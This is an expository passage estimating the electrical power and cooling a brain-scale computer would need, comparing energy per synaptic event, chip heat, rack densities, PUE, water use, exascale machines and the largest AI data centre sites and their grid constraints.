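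### Energy per synaptic event

The smaller of IBM's two runs had an average firing rate of 8.1 spikes per second. With 16 trillion synapses, that is 1.3 × 10^14 synaptic events per simulated second, and each took 3.9 microjoules (a microjoule is a million picojoules). For the macaque model, Golosio and colleagues estimated roughly a billion synaptic events per second under a square millimetre of cortex. At that rate, the 32 areas produce 32 billion events per second, at about 4.5 microjoules each. The energies per event are close, considering that the two runs used different machines, models and software.

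Smaller networks use less energy per synaptic event because fewer messages have to leave the processor. In 2022, Kurth and colleagues reached about 0.33 microjoules per event on an ordinary server, simulating a single cortical microcircuit, the roughly 80,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. The first-generation SpiNNaker used more energy on the same circuit. Van Albada and colleagues measured about 6 microjoules per event in 2018, and Rhodes and colleagues cut that to about 0.6 in 2020.

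| System | Picojoules per synaptic event | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers and GPU clusters | about 4 million | Two simulations of large networks |
| Ordinary server | 330,000 | Measured on one microcircuit |
| First-generation SpiNNaker | 600,000 | Measured on one microcircuit |
| TrueNorth | about 22 | IBM's figure of 46 billion events per joule for a typical network |
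| Hala Point | about 7 | Maximum power divided by Intel's rated 380 trillion synaptic operations per second |
| Human brain | 0.02 to 2 | 20 watts divided by 10^13 to 10^15 events per second |

The server's row isn't equivalent to those for TrueNorth and Hala Point, which look tens of thousands of times more efficient. The server figure covers everything needed to run a particular circuit correctly, including updating neurons that receive no spikes, while the Hala Point figure assumes a chip that is always busy. A brain-sized collection of Hala Points could perform 3 × 10^17 synaptic operations per second, 3,000 times the middle estimate of the brain's activity, so it would be nearly idle. Its power would then depend mostly on how much the chips draw when idle. The true figure for brain-like work must therefore be above 7 picojoules, and SpiNNaker's record on the microcircuit suggests it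 may be far above.

These measurements raise the estimate for the 10^15 target on conventional machines. Reproducing the brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second would take 1.4 megawatts at the Graph500 figure, 33 megawatts at the server's 330,000 picojoules per event, and 400 megawatts at the 4 million picojoules per event that large networks have needed so far. Simulators do more work for each spike than the Graph500 program does for each link, because they keep a separate delay for every synapse and update the neurons many times between spikes.

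### Do these simulations measure anything relevant?

None of these networks did any useful thinking. Feng and colleagues drew the strengths of their synapses at random around an average value. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the mouse model lacks plasticity (the ability of synapses to change with experience), the effects of the brain's slower chemical signals, and detailed input from the senses. He added that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". A critic can argue that the runs measure the power needed to imitate the brain's activity, which may be far more than the power needed to do its work. TrueNorth supports this argument, since imitating that chip on Sequoia took hundreds of thousands of times more power than the chip itself uses.

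Random synapses take, if anything, less energy to simulate than useful ones. To deliver a spike, a computer has to send the message, find the synapse and update the receiving neuron, whatever the synapse's strength. A network with the right strengths and the same firing rates would use at least as much energy.

Simulating a real brain would probably take more power. Feng and colleagues saved memory by not storing their synapses. The synapses were random, so the program could generate them again from the same starting number each time a neuron fired. In a test on 144 nodes, this cut memory use to 22% of the original, while the best method that stored the synapses cut it to 65%. A real brain's synapses hold what the person has learned, so a program would have to store them, which would take about three times as much memory as regenerating them. Simulating plasticity would also require the program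 to write to memory, not just read from it.

The reply is valid only for a plan to copy the brain's wiring and spikes. The simulations show that such a copy would need hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts on today's general-purpose machines, and terawatts if it had to include the electrical behaviour of each neuron. They don't establish a minimum or maximum power for a program that does the brain's work by some other method.

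## Allowing for heat: chips, racks and cooling

The hundreds of megawatts needed to copy the brain's wiring and spikes would also have to leave the building as heat. Computers do no mechanical work, and the signals they send out carry almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a US study of why processors stopped getting faster, therefore treats a chip's power use and its heat output as one number. Coolant has to remove the heat as fast as the chip produces it, or the chip gets hotter until it fails.

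### Where a chip's heat comes from

A chip represents a 1 as a charged wire and a 0 as an uncharged one. Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes to reach a given voltage. Charging the wire draws an energy of capacitance × voltage² from the supply. Half of that turns to heat in the transistor that does the charging, and the other half turns to heat when another transistor drains the wire back to 0. Repeating this at every tick of the clock gives the switching power:

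**switching power = capacitance switched per cycle × voltage² × clock frequency**

Suppose a chip switches a capacitance of 2 × 10^-7 farads in each cycle, at 1 volt and 2 billion cycles a second. It gives off 400 watts of heat. At 0.7 volts and the same clock speed it would give off 196 watts, so cutting the voltage by 30% roughly halves the heat.

For decades, engineers could lower the voltage without any sacrifice by making transistors smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor keeps the power per square millimetre of chip constant, even though the chip has more transistors and they switch faster. The table shows the effect of shrinking transistors by the usual factor of 1.4 in one generation, both with the voltage reduced by the same factor and with it unchanged.

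| Change in one generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in the same area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Capacitance per gate | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | unchanged |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| **Power from the same area** | **unchanged** | **× 2** |

Leakage ended the scaling in the favourable column in the early to mid-2000s. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier. The height of this barrier, called the threshold voltage, has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. Heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier even when the transistor is off. According to the National Research Council, this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage was too small to matter, but lowering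 them to 300 would multiply it by 100,000. Designers did best to stop lowering thresholds when leakage reached about 30% of the switching power, and voltages have fallen very little since.

Chip designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed, by splitting each instruction into smaller steps. Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its 486 after allowing for better transistors, but used 23 times the power, or about four times the energy per instruction. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that Intel dropped a planned 4 GHz processor because its heat would have needed awkward cooling. Ulmann's *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023) notes that clock speeds have barely risen in the two decades since.

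Each new generation of chips still has more transistors, but not enough power to run them all at full speed. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off. They can leave it off, run the whole chip more slowly, or fill the space with specialised circuits that take turns running. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) describes the specialised circuits as a perfect fit, because they are idle most of the time. Neuromorphic chips also suit this constraint, because they do little until a spike arrives.

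### From the chip to the rack

Air cooling can handle far more than the 130 watts per chip that the National Research Council called its physical limit in 2011. Many servers now cool 700-watt H100s with air, using much larger heat sinks and stronger fans. Nvidia's newer Rubin accelerators run at up to 1,800 watts, according to TechRadar's *Got a spare $50,000*. Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* lists 3,600 watts for the planned Rubin Ultra, which puts four computing chips in one package.

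Builders accept this much heat in one place because sending data farther takes more time and energy. The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025) estimates that communication within a chip may be a thousand times faster than communication between chips, and use a hundredth of the energy. The same reasoning applies to racks, the cabinets that hold servers. In NVIDIA's specifications for a Vera Rubin rack, the links among its 72 GPUs carry 216 terabytes a second, while the connections that leave the rack carry 32.4.

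The result is a steep rise in power per rack. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked more than 800 owners and operators about their sites, and 4 to 5 kilowatts was still the most common density. Only 24% had any rack at 30 kilowatts or more. AI racks are far beyond that:

| Rack | Power (kW) |
|---|---|
| Most common in ordinary data centres | 4 to 5 |
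| Eight servers, each with eight 700-watt GPUs | 47 |
| Nvidia GB300, 72 GPUs | over 120 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, 72 GPUs | 227 |
| LineShine cabinet, 512 processors | 350 to 470 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027 | up to 600 |

The 47-kilowatt figure comes from *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), and the GB300 figure from *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). The 227 kilowatts is the load for which the server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling in *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, so a rack may normally draw less. LineShine's low figure covers only the processors, and its high figure is the whole machine's 42.2 megawatts divided by the 90 cabinets that Cozma reports. The last row is Nvidia's plan, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). It is consistent with the chip figure, since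 144 packages at 3,600 watts draw 518 kilowatts before counting anything else in the rack.

### Why air gives way to water

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1,200 joules. Warming a cubic metre of water by the same amount takes about 4.2 million joules, some 3,500 times as much. Removing 120 kilowatts from a rack with a coolant that warms by 10 °C therefore takes 10 cubic metres of air a second, or 2.9 litres of water a second. That much air would blow through the front of an ordinary rack at roughly 30 kilometres an hour.

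Fan power makes this worse because it rises with the cube of the airflow. If a 30-kilowatt rack uses 3 kilowatts for fans, a 120-kilowatt rack of the same size would need four times the airflow and 64 times the fan power, or 192 kilowatts. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* also concludes that the fans would use more energy than the processors.

Industry sources disagree about how much power a rack can draw before it needs liquid cooling instead of air. Sty's *Designing for AI Workloads*, a column for mechanical engineers, considers air sufficient for racks of 10 to 20 kilowatts. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the limit at 20 to 30 kilowatts, and *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* claims unanimous agreement on roughly 35. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises and certifies data centres, allows up to 50 if the coolers stand right next to the racks. The spread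 is unsurprising, since the limit depends on how much fan power, noise and floor space an operator will tolerate. An accelerator rack above 100 kilowatts exceeds all of these limits.

*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) sorts the alternatives by how close the liquid gets to the heat:

- **Room:** chilled water cools the air of the room, and fans push that air through ordinary servers.
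- **Rack:** a water-filled heat exchanger in the rack's rear door catches the hot exhaust.
- **Direct-to-chip:** water runs through metal plates fixed to the processors, and air cools whatever is left.
- **Immersion:** the whole server sits in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity.

Direct-to-chip cooling has become the standard for AI racks. Immersion cooling is attractive in theory, but it costs more and is hard to fit into existing buildings. In its Rubin servers, Nvidia has extended cold plates to every chip and removed the fans (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin servers ditch fans for liquid cooling*).

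The water then has to lose its heat outdoors. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, can do this in any weather but use a lot of electricity. Cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water, and dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, need only pumps and fans, but they can't cool the water below a limit set by the weather. Using warmer cooling water therefore saves energy. A processor can run at 70 °C or more, so water at 40 °C can still cool it.

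Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled sites with a year of weather from 57 cities. Cooling towers alone were enough for at least 99.5% of the year in every climate zone if the water entering the racks could be as warm as 33 °C. Dry coolers needed a limit of 49 °C to do the same. NVIDIA specifies 45 °C for Rubin, and at that temperature dry coolers would be enough on about 77% of the world's land. The liquid systems used 25% to 56% less energy for cooling than efficient air cooling at typical temperatures.

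### Converting IT power to facility power

PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power, measures all this overhead. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the average fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014. It has fallen little since, reaching 1.52 in 2026. Donnellan and colleagues explain that progress slowed because operators had already made the cheap improvements, such as separating hot air from cold, and because old buildings remain in use. New sites routinely achieve 1.3 or lower.

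The best supercomputer centres are far ahead of that. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has run four leading machines in turn, and its director of computing and facilities gives their figures in slides titled *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*:

| Machine | Cooling | IT power (MW) | PUE | Overhead (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar, 2009 | Chilled air | 7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Titan, 2012 | Air and refrigerant | 9 | 1.29 | 2.6 |
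| Summit, 2017 | Air and cold plates, 21 °C water | 13 | 1.03 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Frontier, 2021 | Cold plates, water up to 32 °C | 29 | about 1.03 | about 0.9 |

Frontier draws four times Jaguar's power with a third of the overhead. Rogers says that 95% of its heat goes straight into water, and that the laboratory has reached the point of diminishing returns. Measurements support this. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, analysed Frontier's records for 2023 at ten-minute intervals and found a PUE of about 1.05, with higher values when the machine was lightly loaded but the pumps kept running. Using a model, they estimated that about 85 megawatt-hours of cooling energy could have been avoided that year, less than 0.1% of the computer's own energy use.

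The table applies three values of PUE to estimates already reached for brain-like work.

| Machine | IT power | PUE 1.05 | PUE 1.3 | PUE 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers 10^14 synaptic events a second, at the CoreWeave cluster's energy per event | 1.4 MW | 1.5 MW | 1.8 MW | 2.1 MW |
| Updates every synapse each millisecond | 172 MW | 181 MW | 224 MW | 261 MW |
| Simulates neurons' electrical behaviour, at best | 83 GW | 87 GW | 108 GW | 126 GW |

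For a purpose-built machine at a new, well-designed site, a PUE between 1.05 and 1.1 is reasonable, and 1.3 is a cautious figure. The survey average is the wrong choice because it describes buildings full of 5-kilowatt racks, while a machine made of dense accelerators would need liquid cooling from the start. The higher numbers apply to someone who plans to use an existing building. Raising the PUE from 1.05 to 1.52 adds 80 megawatts to the middle machine, about twice what LineShine draws.

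### What PUE hides

Fans inside a server count as IT power, so removing them can make PUE look worse. If a site's servers draw 100 kilowatts, including 15 for fans, and cooling and electrical losses take another 30, its PUE is 1.30. If liquid cooling eliminates the fans and the other 30 kilowatts stay the same, the total drops from 130 to 115 kilowatts, but the PUE rises to 115 ÷ 85, or 1.35. For this reason, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2020) also tracks ITUE, which divides the power entering the servers by the power that reaches the processors, memory and other working parts. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.53 with fans and 1.35 without them, so the combined figure falls when total power does.

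Warmer cooling water lowers the PUE, but it also makes the chips hotter, and hotter transistors leak more current. Zhang and colleagues combined their cooling model with measurements of GPUs running a training program. With cooling towers, total energy use was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, the PUE kept falling but total energy use rose.

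PUE also doesn't count water use. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that cools entirely by evaporation loses about 1.5 litres for every kilowatt-hour its computers use. Zhang and colleagues calculated between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the climate and the water temperature. According to Rogers, Oak Ridge must add 200,000 gallons of water a day to its cooling towers. At Frontier's average power of 18 megawatts, that is about 1.75 litres per kilowatt-hour.

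A 172-megawatt brain simulation that used water at that rate would need about 700 million gallons a year. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, 29% of the city's consumption. Dry coolers would avoid nearly all of this water use. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, dry coolers also had a slightly lower PUE than cooling towers in about three-quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature. Water use therefore matters when choosing a site and a cooling system, but it would seldom prevent a machine from being built.

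### How the brain stays cool

The brain is cooled by blood that arrives at body temperature, about 37 °C. Roughly 750 millilitres flow through the brain every minute, or 13 grams a second, and each gram takes about 3.6 joules to warm by one degree. Carrying off the brain's 20 watts of heat therefore warms the blood by about 0.4 °C. The blood then mixes with the rest of the circulation, and the body loses the heat through the skin and the breath.

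Blood cools the brain as a cold plate cools a chip, by passing very close to the heat source. Capillaries run within a few hundredths of a millimetre of almost every neuron. At 37 °C, blood would count as warm-water cooling in a data centre, but the brain tolerates much less warming than a chip. If it used 200 watts with the same blood flow, the blood would leave more than 4 °C warmer than it came in, and the tissue would be at the temperature of a dangerous fever. A processor can run tens of degrees hotter than its coolant, and that difference drives a lot of heat out of a small area.

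A brain gives off about 15 watts of heat per litre. A 120-kilowatt rack with a volume of about 1,600 litres gives off 75 watts per litre, five times as much. The million-fold gap in power between a supercomputer and a brain therefore comes mostly from the supercomputer's much larger size.

### Density and total power

Heat limits a computer in two ways that need different remedies. Heat density, the heat produced in a given space, limits how tightly a builder can pack the machine, and so affects how far its signals travel. The machine's total power limits how large it can be.

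Heat density can be reduced simply by using more space. *Cognitive Infrastructure* describes a hall with 1,600 racks on 35,000 square feet, or about 2 square metres each. At that spacing, the 172-megawatt machine would need about 760 racks of 227 kilowatts and a hall 40 metres square. With ordinary 5-kilowatt racks, it would need more than 34,000 of them and a hall about 260 metres square. Light travels 200 metres per microsecond in glass fibre, so a signal would cross the larger hall in about 1.3 microseconds, while a typical brain simulation has a time step of a millisecond, nearly 800 times as long.

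Spreading out would increase the energy used for communication, because messages would pass through more switches. The low-density hall would also probably use air cooling. Oak Ridge calculated that air cooling in its climate could not achieve a PUE below 1.4, which would turn 172 megawatts of IT power into a total of 241 megawatts.

Chips are also still some way below the limit on heat density. An H100 gives off at most about 90 watts per square centimetre of its main chip, while Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory design that removed 3,000 watts per square centimetre by running water through microscopic channels, using 0.9 watts for pumping. This margin explains why *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* could argue in 2016 that getting heat out of the chip was not the main problem.

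Better cooling reduces total power very little. At a PUE of 1.05, a cooling system that used no electricity would save the 172-megawatt machine only 9 megawatts.

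## Comparing the total with the power a site can get

A grid connection has to cover the hottest afternoon of the year, when the cooling plant works hardest. This comparison therefore needs a peak PUE, which is higher than the annual average of 1.05 to 1.1 that a well-designed site can reach. The default in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research group that follows trends in AI, is a peak of about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. At 1.2, the three targets need this much facility power:

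| Efficiency | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, the Green500 leader (73.28 GFLOPS/W) | 16 kW | 16 MW | 164 GW |
| A large machine on HPL (60 GFLOPS/W) | 20 kW | 20 MW | 200 GW |
| AI accelerators at FP8 (1,200 GFLOPS/W) | 1 kW | 1 MW | 10 GW |

Without cooling, the KAIROS row would be 13.6 kilowatts, 13.6 megawatts and 136 gigawatts.

The figure for AI accelerators is El Capitan's mixed-precision result, doubled to allow for FP8, and data from an AI site support it. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has about 824 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI expected it to hold the equivalent of a million H100 processors by November 2026, or about 824 watts for each H100. If every arithmetic unit were always busy, the site would perform 2,400 billion FP8 operations per joule, so a figure of 1,200 billion corresponds to keeping the units busy half the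 time.

Most of the table is too favourable to a brain simulation, because each row assumes a program that reuses its data heavily. The machine that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 172 megawatts for its memory reads, or 206 megawatts with cooling, rather than 1 or 20. The 10-gigawatt cell is also too favourable, because models of a neuron's electrical behaviour probably need at least 32 bits per number, and the best case for them is about 100 gigawatts.

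### The 20-megawatt goal for exascale

Supercomputer builders used to regard 20 megawatts as the most that one machine should draw. The number comes from *ExaScale Computing Study*, a 2008 study led by Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. DARPA commissioned it to find out how to build an exascale machine by 2015.

The 20-megawatt limit came from a budget, not a physical law. At the usual estimate of a million dollars per megawatt per year, the electricity would cost $20 million a year, about as much as a government laboratory could be expected to pay for one computer. Reaching an exaflop/s on 20 megawatts requires 50 GFLOPS/W. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, ran at just over a petaflop/s on about 2.3 megawatts, so a thousand Roadrunners would have drawn 2.3 gigawatts. Builders had to improve efficiency more than a hundredfold.

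Kogge's group designed the lowest-power machine it could justify, with 166 million simple processor cores, 742 to a chip, running at only 1.5 GHz to save power. It would still have drawn about 67 megawatts, and the group concluded that power was the hardest problem in reaching exascale.

The machines that eventually reached 10^18 FLOP/s resemble the design by Kogge's group in that they do most of their arithmetic on large numbers of slow parallel units. Frontier, for example, has four accelerators for each ordinary processor. Kogge's group also limited the memory in its design to about 3.6 petabytes, or less than a hundredth of a byte for each FLOP/s, when designers had traditionally wanted about one byte. Those 3.6 petabytes could still hold 10^15 one-byte synaptic weights three times over.

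Reading those weights quickly is much harder. All of LineShine's processors together can read about 1.8 × 10^17 bytes a second from their fastest memory, so the machine could update 10^15 synapses at most 180 times a second, while the middle target requires 1,000. Builders met the efficiency goal largely by adding arithmetic capacity, which a brain simulation of this kind barely uses.

The US Department of Energy, which paid for the American machines, later widened its power allowance to between 20 and 30 megawatts. The power figures below are the ones TOP500 lists for the HPL benchmark, and they exclude cooling.

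| Machine | First passed an exaflop/s | Speed (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) | Power per exaflop/s (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (US) | 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 18.2 |
| Aurora (US) | 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 38.2 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| LineShine (China) | 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 19.2 |

Of the five machines, only JUPITER draws less than 20 megawatts in total. Four meet the study's efficiency target, though Frontier did so seven years after DARPA's target date. The operators of El Capitan and LineShine then built well past one exaflop/s and accepted the larger power bill, so 20 megawatts was not a fixed limit for government-funded centres.

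### The largest AI sites

AI companies have gone far beyond anything in that table. Epoch AI estimates power from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, permits and company disclosures, or from the number of chips on a site where someone has published it. Its November 2026 figures count IT power only:

| Site | User | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
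| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI and others | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | not in the top five | |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft and OpenAI | not in the top three | 2,263 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | not in the top three | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | not in the top three | 1,632 | 2028 |

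For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so New Carlisle's capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures are for capacity, and a site may draw less.

At its default PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle, which Amazon runs, would need about 1,240 megawatts with cooling. Colossus 2 has less computing equipment but may need a bigger power supply, about 1,320 megawatts, because its default PUE is 1.4.

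Epoch AI's overview *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest single site since mid-2024, and a construction time of under two years from empty land for the biggest projects. Growth from New Carlisle today to Fairwater in the second quarter of 2028 would be slower, at about one doubling in 16 months. The slower rate may be due more to gaps in the data than to the industry itself, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, and a site that opens in 2028 could still break ground next year.

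Sites this large are concentrated in the United States, so a builder in Europe or China can't assume that a gigawatt site will be available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, found that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle. Huawei's site at Horinger, in northern China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

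### Why more megawatts take so long

Electricity spreads over every available path, so a large new load or power station changes the flow on distant lines as well as on its own connection. Before connecting one, the grid operator must calculate the new flows and check whether any line or transformer would overload. If so, the applicant has to wait for the upgrade and often pays for part of it. If an applicant drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for others.

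These studies have a long backlog. The median wait for a power station to connect has grown from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. A developer who can build a data centre in under two years may therefore finish it long before the power station meant to supply it can connect.

Many developers generate their own power on the site to avoid the wait. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky's (2026) survey for Epoch AI, describes the quickest example, in which xAI (now SpaceXAI) used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Wind and solar make up most new American capacity, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, considers them mostly unsuitable because AI data centres need power at all hours. Ostrovsky still expects solar to play a large part, but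 notes that today's batteries run down after a few hours.

On-site power can involve a long wait too, because makers of the largest gas turbines had sold several years of output in advance by 2025. Developers in a hurry therefore take smaller, less efficient turbines. Haste can also lead to pollution. In Ostrovsky's example, the turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

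Both routes need large transformers, which step power down from the hundreds of thousands of volts on transmission lines to a voltage the site can distribute. Manufacturers build the biggest ones to order, and the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in 2025 at 128 weeks, almost two and a half years. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, lists the transformer supply chain as a strategic bottleneck, along with connection queues and local permits.

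Large companies have also begun to buy nuclear power years in advance. According to NYU DRI, Meta has agreements for up to 6.6 gigawatts, Amazon has secured 1.92 gigawatts through 2042, and Microsoft has a 20-year deal to restart the Three Mile Island plant. A university or national laboratory that wanted a brain-scale computer would have to compete with them for power.

The price of electricity is a weaker obstacle than delay. Quartz (2026) reports that Stargate, OpenAI's programme with Oracle and SoftBank, had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of more than $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the lowest inflation-adjusted US price since 2000 in Ostrovsky's chart, that costs $1.3 billion a year, so five years of electricity would cost about 12%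 of the initial investment. A developer spending $57 billion would be unlikely to abandon a site because the price of power doubled.

Neighbours may object sooner, since they pay for the same grid. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's poor forecasts, and note that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in the states with the most data centres often rose less than in the country as a whole. New customers can lower everyone's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs when it has spare capacity, but can raise them when the utility has to build more.

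Whoever is right about the cause, political opposition has grown. The Carnegie Endowment sees grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition all becoming tighter constraints in the United States. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned in the midterm elections on utility bills that they blamed on data centres.

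### Does power limit AI construction now?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview in late 2025 that the company was short of power and no longer short of GPUs. *AI’s bottleneck is power*, a newsletter post by ruima, summarises the interview and explains that chips sit idle if no building with a live power connection is ready for them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in November 2025 that China would win the AI race because it can build power stations faster.

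Policy researchers in Washington have made similar arguments. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a severe near-term shortage of electricity. IFP concludes that most new AI data centres will have to be built abroad if US generation keeps growing at its recent rate.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) replies that people overstate the bottleneck. Ostrovsky gives two main reasons. US generation has been flat for decades because demand was flat, so past growth is a poor guide to how fast it can grow. Electricity also costs little compared with the chips, so anyone who can afford the chips can probably outbid other users for power or pay for turbines.

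The existing grid may also have a lot of spare capacity, because utilities build for a few hours of extreme demand a year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could free up 76 gigawatts by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, as long as they made the cuts at peak times. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. For one machine, a 0.25% cut is equivalent to switching off entirely for about 22 hours a year. A brain-scale computer could probably tolerate that, though one meant to run in real time would fall 22 hours behind.

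Works in Progress calls electricity the primary bottleneck, but it attributes this to delays in connecting power plants and data centres to the grid, not to an energy shortage. Epoch AI accepts that grid connections have held companies back, so the remaining disagreement is about whether companies can pay to get round the delays quickly enough. The evidence so far favours Epoch AI's view that they can. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had the equivalent of 370,000 H100s in October 2025, just before Nadella's complaint, and Epoch AI expected it to have 740,000 by June 2026.

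But a list of sites under construction leaves out those that never got power, and nobody knows how much faster the industry would have grown if sites could get power connections on demand. Power could be slowing the industry even while the largest site doubles every ten months.

The power shortage matters less for a brain-scale computer than for the AI industry. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and companies want to add tens of gigawatts more. A single 200-megawatt machine needs about a sixth of the power New Carlisle can already draw. The first phase of the chip factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is building in Arizona will also use 200 megawatts.

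### Which machines fit on which site

Universities on the TOP500 list commonly run machines that draw 50 to 500 kilowatts, so half a megawatt is a reasonable upper limit for a laboratory. The limit for a supercomputer centre is about 50 megawatts, based on LineShine's power use including cooling. For an AI site, the limit is New Carlisle's 1.2 gigawatts today and Fairwater's planned 2.7 gigawatts in 2028. The table below also includes the energy that real programs have needed for brain-like work, and uses a PUE of 1.2 throughout.

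| Target (FLOP/s) | What the machine does | Facility power | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | FP8 work that reuses its data heavily | 1 kW | Laboratory |
| 10^15 | Work as efficient as HPL | 16 to 20 kW | Laboratory |
| 10^15 | The brain's spike traffic, at the CoreWeave cluster's energy per event | 1.7 MW | Supercomputer centre |
| 10^15 | The same traffic, at an ordinary server's energy per event | 40 MW | The largest supercomputer centres |
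| 10^15 | The same traffic, at the energy per event of large neuron simulations | 480 MW | The largest AI sites |
| 10^18 | FP8 work that reuses its data heavily | 1 MW | Supercomputer centre |
| 10^18 | Work as efficient as HPL | 16 to 20 MW | Supercomputer centre |
| 10^18 | Updating every synapse each millisecond, at LineShine's best memory speed | 206 MW | The largest AI sites |
| 10^18 | The same speed, at LineShine's efficiency in its whole-brain run | 1.7 GW | No site now, Fairwater in 2028 |
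| 10^22 | FP8 work that reuses its data heavily | 10 GW | No site |
| 10^22 | Neurons' electrical behaviour, at best | 100 GW | No site |
| 10^22 | Neurons' electrical behaviour, at a tenth of HPL's efficiency | 2,000 GW | No site |

The 10^15 rows range from the power a kettle uses to about two-fifths of New Carlisle's. Some existing site could power the machine in each row, so for this target the available power affects who could build the computer much more than whether anyone could.

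The 1.7-gigawatt row is the only one close to what a site can supply. If New Carlisle's true capacity is at the top of Epoch AI's error range, the site could already just power that simulation. If the estimate is right, the site could run it at about three-quarters of the brain's speed, which is slower than real time but would still be useful to a scientist who wanted to study the result.

No single site could power the computers in the 10^22 rows. The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, so even the FP8 case, which the equations probably rule out, would need more than one such station. Ostrovsky thinks all US AI data centres together could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* treats 50 gigawatts as a little under 5% of US generating capacity, which puts total capacity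 somewhat above 1,000 gigawatts. The last row would need roughly twice that total.

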